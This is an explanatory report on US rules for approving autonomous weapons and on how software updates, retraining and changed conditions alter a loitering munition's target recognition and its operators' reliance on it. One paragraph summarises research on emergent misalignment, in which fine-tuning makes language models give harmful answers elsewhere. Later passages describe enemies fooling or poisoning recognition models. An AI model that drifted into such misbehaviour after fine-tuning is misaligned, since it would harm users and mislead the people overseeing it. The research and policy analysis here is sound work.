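Before the munition's formal development, the senior officials would have only a design to judge. They could ask whether the planned camera gives the operator enough time, whether the trials will include netted vehicles, and what the lawyer said about surrendering crews. Refusing at this point would cost little compared with refusing after production. Before fielding, they could compare the trial results with the plan they approved. If they refuse, the department may not field the munition. A version that differs substantially from the approved one needs a new review.

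### What the Pentagon has disclosed

Very little is public about how this review works in practice. It dates from the directive's first version, in November 2012. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, were in it or would need it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

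The 2019 statement has several possible explanations. Perhaps no service had a weapon ready for formal development that fell outside the exemptions. A service may have kept a design semi-autonomous to avoid the review, in which case the rule influenced the weapon without anyone applying it. Or a programme may have wrongly judged itself exempt. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the written determinations that each exempt programme is supposed to keep.

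Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon by July 2026, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. Some projects could produce such a weapon, such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis. Because officials refuse to discuss the reviews, the lack of reports is weak evidence that the United States has not fielded one.

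The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires the Department of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members can use these reports to ask why a particular weapon was approved. The reports need not be made public, however, and no official count of approvals and refusals seems to have been published.

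The secrecy also makes planning harder for the programmes, because a manager setting the munition's schedule can't look up how long earlier reviews took or what evidence satisfied the officials.

### Criticisms and official replies

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who will determine it. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". This change matters less for the senior review, because these weapons still "must be approved" under the directive.

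In a 2016 statement recounted by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness, explaining that the definition was deliberately open because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The senior review could still supply a definition for each weapon. For the munition, the officials could record the seven seconds and the size of the box. Exempt weapons do not go through this review, so the programme office has to supply the definition.

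A related objection to the exemptions concerns munitions whose model proposes targets for an operator to confirm. These are semi-autonomous and need no senior approval. Yet if operators accept most of the model's errors, as people did with random advice in the drone experiments, those errors can kill almost as often as an autonomous weapon's. The argument for the exemption is that an operator who selects each target has a real opportunity to refuse, and that senior officials could not personally examine every guided missile. This is persuasive where trials have shown that operators do refuse bad targets, but the directive does not make such a trial a condition of the exemption.

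When the directive was revised in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives requests for the review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he called the revision "not a major policy change" and said it clarified the language for people inside and outside the Pentagon. He also stressed that the directive sets requirements for all weapons and does not prohibit any particular one.

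Critics saw the clarification as a way to speed up fielding. Klare (2023), writing for the US-based Arms Control Association, said the revision seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. He told Breaking Defense that it was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers". Other experts told the outlet that the flow chart and the working group had turned an amorphous review into a procedure people could follow, without adding major new limits. Both descriptions can be true, since a clear procedure helps a sound weapon get approved and also prevents a programme manager from claiming that nobody knew whether the munition needed approval.

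The review also involves no outside body. Every official who signs belongs to the department that wants the weapon, and only federal employees and serving military personnel can join the working group. Horowitz described the group to Breaking Defense as "good governance" and said that senior reviewers still make the decision. That addresses the concern that a committee might dilute their responsibility, but not the concern about independence. An outside body would need access to secret test results and would slow urgent decisions, but it would have no stake in the weapon's success. Among the people already involved, the tester and the General Counsel's representative come closest to that independence, though they only advise.

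### The memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. Annual reviews would suit the technology better than the gap of more than ten years between the first two versions, but the rules may change between the two approvals of a weapon that takes several years to build.

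The memorandum doesn't state whether the senior review should become stricter or looser. The new text has to respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider AI policy, which could support either change. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to deploy a weapon quickly might consider the second set of approvals such a barrier. Agencies must also ensure rigorous testing and prevent companies from materially modifying systems that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would bar the munition's supplier from retraining the model and installing it without telling the government.

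The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use stays within constitutional and civil liberties protections. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command, not with external regulators. A directive written to match the memorandum is unlikely to add an outside reviewer.

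Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter obtained by DefenseScoop what the department was doing to prevent policy changes made in a "compressed" period from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Ninety days is short for revising a policy that several offices must apply, though it could be enough to clarify a few definitions.

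Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and how it would classify AI agents that draw up courses of action for commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a targeting program at headquarters might need senior approval even if it controls no munition directly. This would extend the review to software it does not now cover, but it could also give the working group more cases than it can handle unless the new text included a threshold.

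The deadline has passed, and no revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The department may have issued one without publishing it, and the memorandum calls for a classified annex. A programme office about to submit a weapon should ask the Under Secretary for Policy's staff which text applies and record the answer in the file.

### The Coons-Reed bill

Because a single memorandum can reopen the directive, Congress has a reason to put the review into statute. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would do so. It would also make it US policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" in defence as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight.

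The bill copies much of the directive's checklist but changes who decides. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would verify the weapon at both stages, and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition would no longer take part in the decision. An advantage is that one official with an engineering staff would follow the weapon from design to fielding and could not later blame two colleagues. But that official also oversees research and development, so might judge a weapon the same office had promoted. A single official is also easier to pressure than three, and the policy under secretary is probably better placed to ask how a weapon might affect allies or escalate a crisis.

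Two other changes would make the review stricter. It would begin before prototyping. Under the directive, it begins before formal development, by which time a unit may already have grown attached to a prototype. The testing office would also have to check how autonomous weapons perform against enemies who adapt, whether or not the weapons are on the oversight list.

The bill's coverage is less clear. It would extend the review from autonomous weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include software that recommends targets. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a supplier could argue that its targeting software is exempt. The bill would also sort weapons by risk into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 means little or no risk to life if the weapon fails, and Level 2 means moderate to high risk. Neither level specifies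 what an operator must be able to see or stop, and the review is the same for both.

The bill would also widen the effect of the exemptions. An exempt ship's gun must currently satisfy the directive's rules on human judgment and testing. The bill's versions of those rules would not apply to it, because the testing duty covers only systems subject to the bill's general policy. The directive's rules could still apply to such weapons if the rewritten text keeps them.

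One exception would let the Secretary use a weapon that no operator monitors continuously, if the Secretary finds through the review that it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This would give Congress an outside check on these weapons, which the directive lacks. The bill would also require yearly reports to the committees until 2037 and limit each verification to three years.

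### The Senate committee's version and its rivals

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence authorization bill 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Arms Control Today reported that the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows Coons and Reed, and substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

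Under the committee's text, designers would have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment", so most of the practical constraint would have to come from the accompanying requirements, such as a means of ending an attack. Arms Control Today describes the text as codifying the directive's existing review, which leaves some doubt about whether the committee kept the shift of authority to the under secretary for research and engineering. The text would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

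Other senators wanted firmer limits, including the bans Gillibrand and Slotkin proposed. Gillibrand would also forbid using AI to target nuclear weapons, a ban the committee left out. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Its scope is attractive because the directive exempts from senior review the semi-autonomous munitions that operators may approve without much scrutiny.

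The advantage of a ban over a review is that nobody has to trust the officials who want the weapon. But if trials showed that an unsupervised munition hits fewer civilians than a supervised one, a ban would still forbid the safer weapon. Coons and Reed wrote an exception for that case. Supporters of a review can also point to enemies who jam radio links. According to Just Security, Russia has used a loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. But a review can respond to that pressure only if its officials are willing to refuse a weapon, and no refusal is publicly known.

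Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate each released a version of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, with differences remaining between them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no section on the senior review in its titles on procurement and on research and testing. Negotiators may still have kept the idea, because the Coons-Reed bill would amend acquisition law, which a later title could cover. The research and testing title includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and one on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Neither chamber's version was law on that date, so the 2023 directive remained the latest published rule for a service wanting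 to field the munition.

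## What an update changes in the weapon and for its operators

Suppose the senior officials approve the loitering munition, and the manufacturer later sends the brigade two updates in the same week. The first corrects the battery warning, and the second is a recognition model retrained on pictures of netted vehicles. Both arrive as software files and install in minutes, but engineers can predict the effects of the first far better than those of the second.

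To fix the battery warning, an engineer changes "warn below 10%" to "warn below 20%". A colleague can read that line, list every part of the program that uses it, and test those parts. A change to ordinary code can still have unexpected effects, for example when another function relied on the old fault, but engineers know where to start looking.

A recognition model has no line about netting. It calculates its answer from millions of numbers called parameters. In training, software shows the model a labelled picture, measures the error in its answer, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

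new parameters = old parameters − *s* × *g*

Here *g* is the rate at which the error changes with each parameter, and *s* is a small step size. The software repeats this many thousands of times. The model uses the same parameters to produce its answer for a tractor under a tarpaulin. Unless the training pictures include enough such tractors, nothing in the procedure prevents that answer from changing.

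### Negative flips

Suppose testers run both versions of the model on the same 1,000 pictures. The old model gets 950 right. The new one corrects 40 of the 50 errors but gets 20 pictures wrong that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. The 20 pictures that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips. A test report that gives only the two accuracy figures doesn't show them, because 20 corrections and no new errors would produce the same two-point rise.

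The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), by Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon. They compared two copies of an image model that had the same design and training pictures but different random starting parameters. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on about 5% of the pictures, with no gain in accuracy. Starting the new model from the old one's parameters, as the munition's manufacturer probably would, did not prevent flips.

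The group also replaced a small model with a larger one. The error rate dropped from 30.2% to 25.9%, but the larger model made new errors, or negative flips, on 4.9% of all pictures, which is more than the net improvement of 4.3 points. To reduce these flips, the researchers used focal distillation, which penalizes the new model during training when its output differs from the old model's, and penalizes it more heavily on pictures that the old model classified correctly. This cut the flips to 2.9% but raised the overall error rate to 26.3%. Per thousand pictures, that is about twenty fewer new errors and about four more errors in total. This may be worthwhile for a weapon whose operators know the old model well.

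Flips fell further, to 1.6%, when the old and new versions each averaged the answers of sixteen models. A small drone is unlikely to have the computing power to run that many.

Adding target classes was harder to do safely. Yan and colleagues trained an old model on 500 categories and a new one on 1,000, then tested both on the original 500. The error rate rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, with 8% negative flips, and focal distillation reduced these only to about 7%. Adding one class, such as supply trucks, should do much less damage than adding 500, but it would still give the munition's model a new way to mislabel an armoured vehicle. Evidence that the model recognises trucks would therefore not be enough.

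### Regressions in large language models

The problem persists in newer and much larger models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates of openly available language models. In one, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model failed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly.

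That figure is not directly comparable with Amazon's, because Sheng and Lu divide by the old model's correct answers, while Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases. By the Amazon method, the Qwen rate is 12.2%. A contract that limits negative flips should therefore state the denominator.

A software warning about which answers had probably flipped would help the operator. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including low confidence in the new model, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. They used the 3,000 questions to test whether low confidence could pick out the flipped answer from pairs in which only one had flipped. It did so in 82% to 85% of pairs when both answers had been correct before the update. In the field, nobody knows beforehand which of the old model's answers were correct. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for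 guessing.

A headquarters might use a language model to sort intelligence reports by their relevance to a target, with written instructions that staff have tested on one version of the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a civilian form of this task, in which models grade how well a passage answers a search query. They changed only the model, not the instructions. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions, but rose from 39% to 45.1% under another. The headquarters would therefore learn little from a supplier's claim that a new model is better until somebody had tested that model with the headquarters' own instructions.

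Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can have wider side effects. Researchers have found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that this happens because the training examples and the unrelated questions use overlapping internal representations, so training on the examples also changes how the model answers the questions. An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea of a shared internal cause. When the researchers suppressed one pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero.

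*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift a model's safety-related behaviour even when the training task isn't harmful, and that the size and direction of the shifts varied with the model and the type of behaviour. The munition's image model only produces labels and scores, so this risk applies mainly to language models that summarise intelligence or propose targets. If a supplier fine-tunes one of those language models on a new report format, testers can't assume that only its formatting has changed.

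### Operators who know the old model

Operators learn where a model fails. After some months, the brigade's crews may know that the munition mistakes large tractors for tanks at long range, and double-check those targets. An update can make this knowledge out of date.

In the example of 1,000 pictures, suppose that each model error would lead to a wrong attack unless the operator stopped it, and that operators catch nine in ten of the errors they know. With the old model, operators miss 5 of the 50 errors. The new model still makes 10 of the familiar errors, and operators miss 1 of them. It also makes 20 unfamiliar errors, and if operators catch only four in ten of those, they miss 12. Wrong attacks rise from 5 to 13, although the model's errors fall from 50 to 30. Operators would have to catch at least 80% of the unfamiliar errors to keep wrong attacks from rising.

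*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect with paid online workers. The workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but they earned nothing for it. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn from the results, such as failing on every blue square.

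Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, which fell within its old pattern of errors, and their scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and those workers scored worse than they would have with the less accurate version they knew.

The payments help explain why. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object, while one who accepted everything from the improved Marvin would earn 1 cent. The five-point gain in accuracy could not make up for no longer knowing when Marvin was wrong. The penalty for mistakes was deliberately high, however, and with a lower penalty, a more accurate but unfamiliar model could still be the better choice.

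Marvin's workers saw immediately whether each answer was right, but a munition's operator may never find out what was under the netting, and so may take much longer to learn a new pattern. Operators may also fail to notice that anything has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023, *What Lies Beneath?*) asked 252 people to match portraits from the American Civil War with the help of face recognition software, which switched at random and without notice between a 2017 and a 2021 model. After each search, participants had to say whether the model had changed. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

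They also gained little from the better model. It found 76% of the correct matches in the researchers' benchmark, compared with 54% for the old one. But the share of available matches that participants identified rose only from 56% to 63%, and they accepted false matches about as often as before. Each person did only eight searches, so a crew with months of practice might well notice more. Even so, the result is a good reason for a programme office to tell operators about every change of model.

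Telling operators only that an update brings "improved recognition" may not help them much. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and that just announcing an update can help restore trust after failures. Restored trust is useful only if the new model is reliable enough to justify it. Operators need examples of cases the new model classifies differently, such as ten pictures of tractors that the old model did not mark and the new one marks as tanks.

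### Changes outside the recognition model

The weapon's behaviour can also change while the recognition model stays the same. The table shows which evidence each change undermines and what an investigator might see if something goes wrong.

| Change | Test evidence that may no longer hold | Operator knowledge that may no longer hold | How a fault might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operating state | Trials of the sequence from search to attack | What the munition will do next | It hits a correctly recognised vehicle that nobody chose |
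| Confidence threshold | Recall, precision and number of proposals | How often to expect a wrong proposal | Proposals suddenly multiply or dry up |
| Interface | Response times and the share of errors caught | Where to look and what to press | Abort commands come late, though the model works as before |
| Data feed | Results with the old sensor | What a suspicious picture looks like | Errors cluster at one sensor, height or angle |
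| Enemy or environment | The match between trials and combat | Where the model is reliable | Results worsen with no new release to explain it |
| Learning in service | Results for the version that testers examined | Experience gained with another drone | Drones of the same release label one vehicle differently |

An update that adds an operating state can make a munition switch targets even when its recognition software works correctly. Suppose a munition has three states, searching, tracking and engaging, and an update adds a fourth, "reacquiring". If a tracked tank disappears behind a barn, the munition now looks for it for ten seconds and resumes the attack. When another tank of the same model drives out from the other side, the munition may follow that one. The operator's screen shows "tracking" as before, but the operator never chose this vehicle. The new state also raises the number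 of possible transitions between states from six to twelve, so testers have to check that the munition never makes one it shouldn't, such as going straight from reacquiring to engaging.

The confidence threshold is the score above which the munition proposes an attack. Lowering it makes the munition detect more tanks but also flag more tractors. In the earlier valley example, with fifty civilian vehicles for each armoured one, about half of the proposals were right. If a lower threshold raised detection from 95% to 98% and false flags from 2% to 6%, only about a quarter of the proposals would be right. Operators used to refusing about half of them would have to refuse about three-quarters.

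Keeping the same threshold isn't safe either if the model changes, because the same score may mean different things in two models. Mohanty and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.50 for both an old and a new face-recognition model. The old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search, and the new one returned 20. An engineer should therefore set the threshold afresh for each model. For a system that can decline to answer, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes choosing a threshold by measuring how many originally correct answers each option would lose on a set of pictures kept back for the purpose. For the munition, the programme office could limit how many previously detected tanks a new threshold may suppress.

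A changed interface can alter how many of the model's errors people catch, even if the model's error rate stays the same. Suppose an update moves the abort button into a menu to make room for a second video picture. If this raises the time within which 95 out of 100 operators can abort from 7 seconds to 8.5, they still have only 7. Experienced operators may do worse than new ones at first because they reach for the button's old position.

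A new data feed gives the same model different pictures. For example, a munition might rely on radar pictures from another aircraft to recognise vehicles at night or through cloud. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, the statistics of such pictures are highly sensitive to the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measured how the radar's downward viewing angle affects recognition. At angles used in training, recognition was 83% to 89% accurate. When a model was trained at a single angle and tested 15 degrees away, accuracy averaged 57.9%. Shadows and the strongest reflections move as the angle changes, so the same vehicle produces a different picture.

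Training on pictures from more angles did not help when the total number of pictures stayed the same, though a much larger collection might. If an aircraft flies higher to avoid enemy fire, the viewing angle could change without anyone installing an update, and the crew might not think of this as a change to the weapon.

### A changed enemy or environment

Software can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar pictures of vehicles, shows that the same vehicle viewed from the same angle can look clearly different in a different scene. Ordinary camera images pose a similar problem. *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training* (2025) reports that a program that estimates distances from a single driving picture had an average error of 11.5% on familiar daytime scenes, 32.2% at night, and about 30% in fog and 28% in rain. The unfamiliar scenes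 came from a different dataset, so darkness and weather may not account for the whole difference.

Besides changes in appearance, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, lists changes in how common each class is and in the surrounding scene as part of the problem. If harvest brings more tractors into the valley, a larger share of the munition's proposals will be wrong, even if the model recognises each vehicle as well as before. A test that checks only whether the pictures still look familiar could miss this.

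Enemy crews also look for ways to fool the model, and can change their methods faster than the weather changes. A unit that monitors average confidence might notice netting that lowers the model's scores, but it would not notice a decoy that scores high. Missed tanks are even harder to detect, because the munition flies past them and its log contains no proposal to examine. The unit can find them only by comparing the recorded pictures with other evidence, such as where tanks later turned out to be.

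Retraining a model against the enemy's new trick may weaken it against an old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for cases where the new model is fooled by deliberately altered inputs that the old one resisted. If a test team failed to fool the munition with painted patterns, that result applies only to the version it attacked. A new model may be more accurate on ordinary pictures and still be fooled by those patterns.

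### Learning in service

Learning in service, which changes the model's parameters during operations, makes little sense for a single munition that destroys itself in its first successful attack. It is more plausible for a reusable drone, or for a ground station that collects pictures from many flights and passes the adjusted model to the next munition.

The advantage is that the model could adapt to netting within hours. One danger is that it becomes less accurate in conditions it already handled well. When researchers retrained the distance-estimating program on night scenes, its error at night fell from 32.2% to 26.3%, but its error on the original daytime scenes rose from 11.5% to 46.2%. They retrained it before use, so they had a finished version to test on daytime scenes. A drone that adjusted itself to night scenes overnight could fly at dawn before anyone had tested it on daytime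 ones.

Getting labels is another difficulty, because nobody in combat labels thousands of pictures by hand. A model can instead train on its own confident answers as if they were correct, a method called self-training. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, this can amplify the model's existing biases. If it confidently misclassifies a tractor as a tank, it will train on that tractor as an example of a tank. Using operators' decisions as labels helps only if they catch the errors. If they confirm 60% of the model's wrong proposals, that 60% goes back into training marked as correct. An enemy who understands the process could also plant misleading examples.

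Engineers can limit what the software may learn. For instance, they could let it adjust for brightness but lock the parameters it uses to tell tanks from tractors. Testers could then test the munition across the full permitted range of brightness settings, and much of the earlier evidence about recognition might remain useful. Without such limits, there are too many possible versions to test.

After a week of unrestricted learning, sixty drones that started with the same release may carry sixty different models. An operator's experience with one drone is then a poor guide to how another will behave, and the release number no longer identifies which model chose a target. To reproduce an attack, an investigator would need the model's exact parameters at the time, so the drone or ground station has to save a copy each time the parameters change.

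## Deciding whether an upgrade needs new approval

For every update, somebody has to decide which of the earlier steps to repeat. The brigade might only have to record the new version and install it, or it might have to wait for new tests, a new legal review or a new senior approval. Repeating all of these for a corrected battery warning would waste time that testers and reviewers could spend on other weapons, but a retrained recognition model needs at least some of them because the munition's existing approval was for the old software.

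### Triggers in US rules and bills

US rules contain several triggers, or conditions that require someone to repeat a step. Different offices wrote them for different purposes, so an update can meet one condition but not another. The last two rows of the table come from bills that senators introduced in June 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Step to repeat | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved | Senior approval, before formal development and again before fielding | A setting that makes the warhead's fragments spread further |
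| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after the first operational tests, with extra rules for operating states | Tests of safety features and new states, possibly of the whole weapon | A retrained model, if testers check only the operating states |
| Army Regulation 27-53 | A modification substantially changes the intended use or anticipated effects | Legal review | A higher error rate in the same use |
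| Coons-Reed bill | Three years pass, or a variant is not "substantially similar" to a verified weapon | Verification by an under secretary | Many small updates within three years |
| Schiff bill | Monitoring finds that a changed design or environment calls for it | Tests or legal review | Anything the monitoring does not measure |

Under the Department of Defense directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior approval if any of five listed items differs substantially, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". An approval for use against armoured vehicles in open country therefore leaves more room for later changes than an approval for use against two models of tank in one valley. By setting this scope, the officials who sign the first approval also affect, perhaps without realising it, how many upgrades will need a new one.

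The directive doesn't specify whether "algorithms" include a model's learned parameters. If they don't, retraining never counts as changing the algorithm, because the surrounding code stays the same. If they do, every retraining changes the algorithm, and the decision depends entirely on what counts as "substantially". The list also omits the operator's time to intervene. An update that cuts this time from 7 seconds to 4.5 would need new approval only if someone treated the update as a change of algorithm, or if the first approval had recorded the 7 seconds as part of its scope.

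When an upgrade turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, the senior review applies unless the use is exempt, and no one has to find that the weapon is substantially different. Just Security reports that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so changing one sentence in an order may be enough to make them autonomous.

The directive's testing rules have a lower threshold, and they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Any change after the first operational tests requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states and for changes in the state transition matrix, a table showing how the weapon can move between states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can then order tests of each new or revised state. A changed matrix may require new operational tests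 of the whole weapon.

These rules suit ordinary code, whose states an engineer can list. Retraining a model can change what the munition recognizes as a target without changing the state transition matrix. The munition still goes from searching to tracking to engaging, but it may now mistake a tractor for a target. The general rule on safety features covers this case only if testers count correct recognition as a safety feature, and the directive doesn't define "safety features". A separate duty to monitor the weapon partly fills this gap. The service must identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more tests to show that it will still avoid unintended engagements.

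Department policy and Army regulation set different thresholds for legal review. Department policy requires a review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough after a May 2025 symposium. Read literally, that policy would require a legal review even for a corrected battery warning. Under the Army's narrower regulation, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects.

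On a narrow reading, the Army's rule would not require new approval for an update that doubles the rate at which the munition attacks tractors, because the munition is still meant for tanks. The better reading is that extra civilian deaths are a changed effect, because the lawyer relied on a particular error rate when approving the weapon.

Buchan gives two examples to illustrate the "material change" that calls for a new Article 36 review. A state must repeat the review if it modifies software that defends its networks so that the software can pursue attackers into their own networks, but not if it makes a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. These cases are clear, but a retrained model is harder to classify because its function is the same while its reliability may have changed. Buchan says a state must also repeat the review when its legal obligations change, so a new treaty on autonomous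 weapons could require one for a munition that nobody has modified.

Under the U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed, a verification, the bill's equivalent of senior approval, would lapse after three years even if the weapon had not changed. The department would then have to review a fielded weapon "as if it had not been deployed". An expiry date is useful because it makes officials consider slow changes in the enemy or the surroundings, which comparing software versions can't reveal. But a munition updated monthly could go through 36 versions before its verification expired. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

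Under the same bill, a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would automatically count as verified. The bill doesn't specify whether the variant would get a new three-year period or only the time left on the original. It would also let the under secretary "temporarily" waive the updated legal review for more than a year, with no stated maximum, if the weapon is going to a real conflict. Weapons need the most changes when they are used against an enemy, so the waiver could allow the updates that most need legal review to skip it.

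Schiff's bill, also in the U.S. Senate, would require continuous monitoring to identify when a change in design or environment calls for more tests or another legal review. The directive's monitoring rule mentions only tests. The bill would also require explicit human authorisation before a weapon could expand its own permitted actions, targets or area, which would constrain learning in service.

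Neither bill is law. Arms Control Today reported that the House committee's defence bill from June would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the Senate's concerns in mind, but leave most of the detail to it. If the House approach prevails, the Pentagon could still rewrite its own criteria for when an upgrade needs new approval.

### Who decides what is substantial

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for "substantial", because a figure that suits a loitering munition would probably be wrong for a ship's gun. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the department drafted it to be adaptable to new technologies. But when the word is flexible, whoever applies it first has most of the power, and that is usually the office that wants the update.

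The armed service submits the request for senior approval, so someone there must first conclude that the upgrade is substantial. The working group advises only when asked. If the programme office wrongly decides that a retrained model is a minor change, the senior officials may never hear of it.

The directive has a rule on recording exemptions but none on recording a decision that an upgrade stays within an earlier approval. A programme office can still record that decision. One page would be enough to name the approved baseline, list the differences, give the test results and identify the person who judged the differences insubstantial. Without this record, an investigator may be unable to tell whether anyone asked if the upgrade needed new approval.

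In the Army, the National Security Law Division at headquarters conducts the reviews, unless the Army's senior lawyer appoints another office for a particular weapon. A soldier or programme engineer still has to realise that a modification has invalidated the earlier opinion. McKee and Colclough regard the central process as a single point of failure that cannot keep up with changes at the front. They suggest that the Army define "substantial modification" more strictly, and that headquarters could review a base weapon once and leave its modifications to lawyers in the theatre of war.

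A theatre lawyer knows where the brigade is fighting and can call the crew that lost a target, but also advises a commander who wants the munition working by tonight. A stricter definition of which upgrades need new approval would help by giving the lawyer firmer grounds than personal judgment to refuse.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials who take part in the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The directive's separate rules on testing and legal reviews would still apply. A brigade can't make this request itself, so the waiver is of little use for an update needed by morning.

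### Tyres on tanks

Participants at the 2025 symposium discussed a scenario in which an enemy places tyres on its tanks, the friendly force's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives, and engineers update the software. McKee and Colclough write that such updates may have to happen within hours, but they leave open when such retraining requires another legal review.

Suppose the tanks belong to the enemy in the valley and the weapon is the loitering munition, operating in the supervised mode that the senior officials approved. The manufacturer collects pictures of tanks with tyres in the afternoon and delivers a retrained model that night. The target list, the map box and the operator's screen stay the same.

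Of the five items that could require a new senior approval if changed, the mission, environment and target set are the same, and the algorithm differs only in its parameters. The expected countermeasures are harder to judge. If the approval included improvised covers such as branches, netting and scrap, tyres are one more example. If it included only smoke and paint, the programme office has a much weaker case for saying the difference isn't substantial.

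Under the rule on modified weapons, the new model could need approval, even though it might work better than the old one. The rule doesn't require officials to review the old model again, because it hasn't been modified, even though the enemy's new trick with the tyres also takes it outside the conditions they considered. Commanders must still use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, so the brigade can't ignore the tyres just because it hasn't installed a new model.

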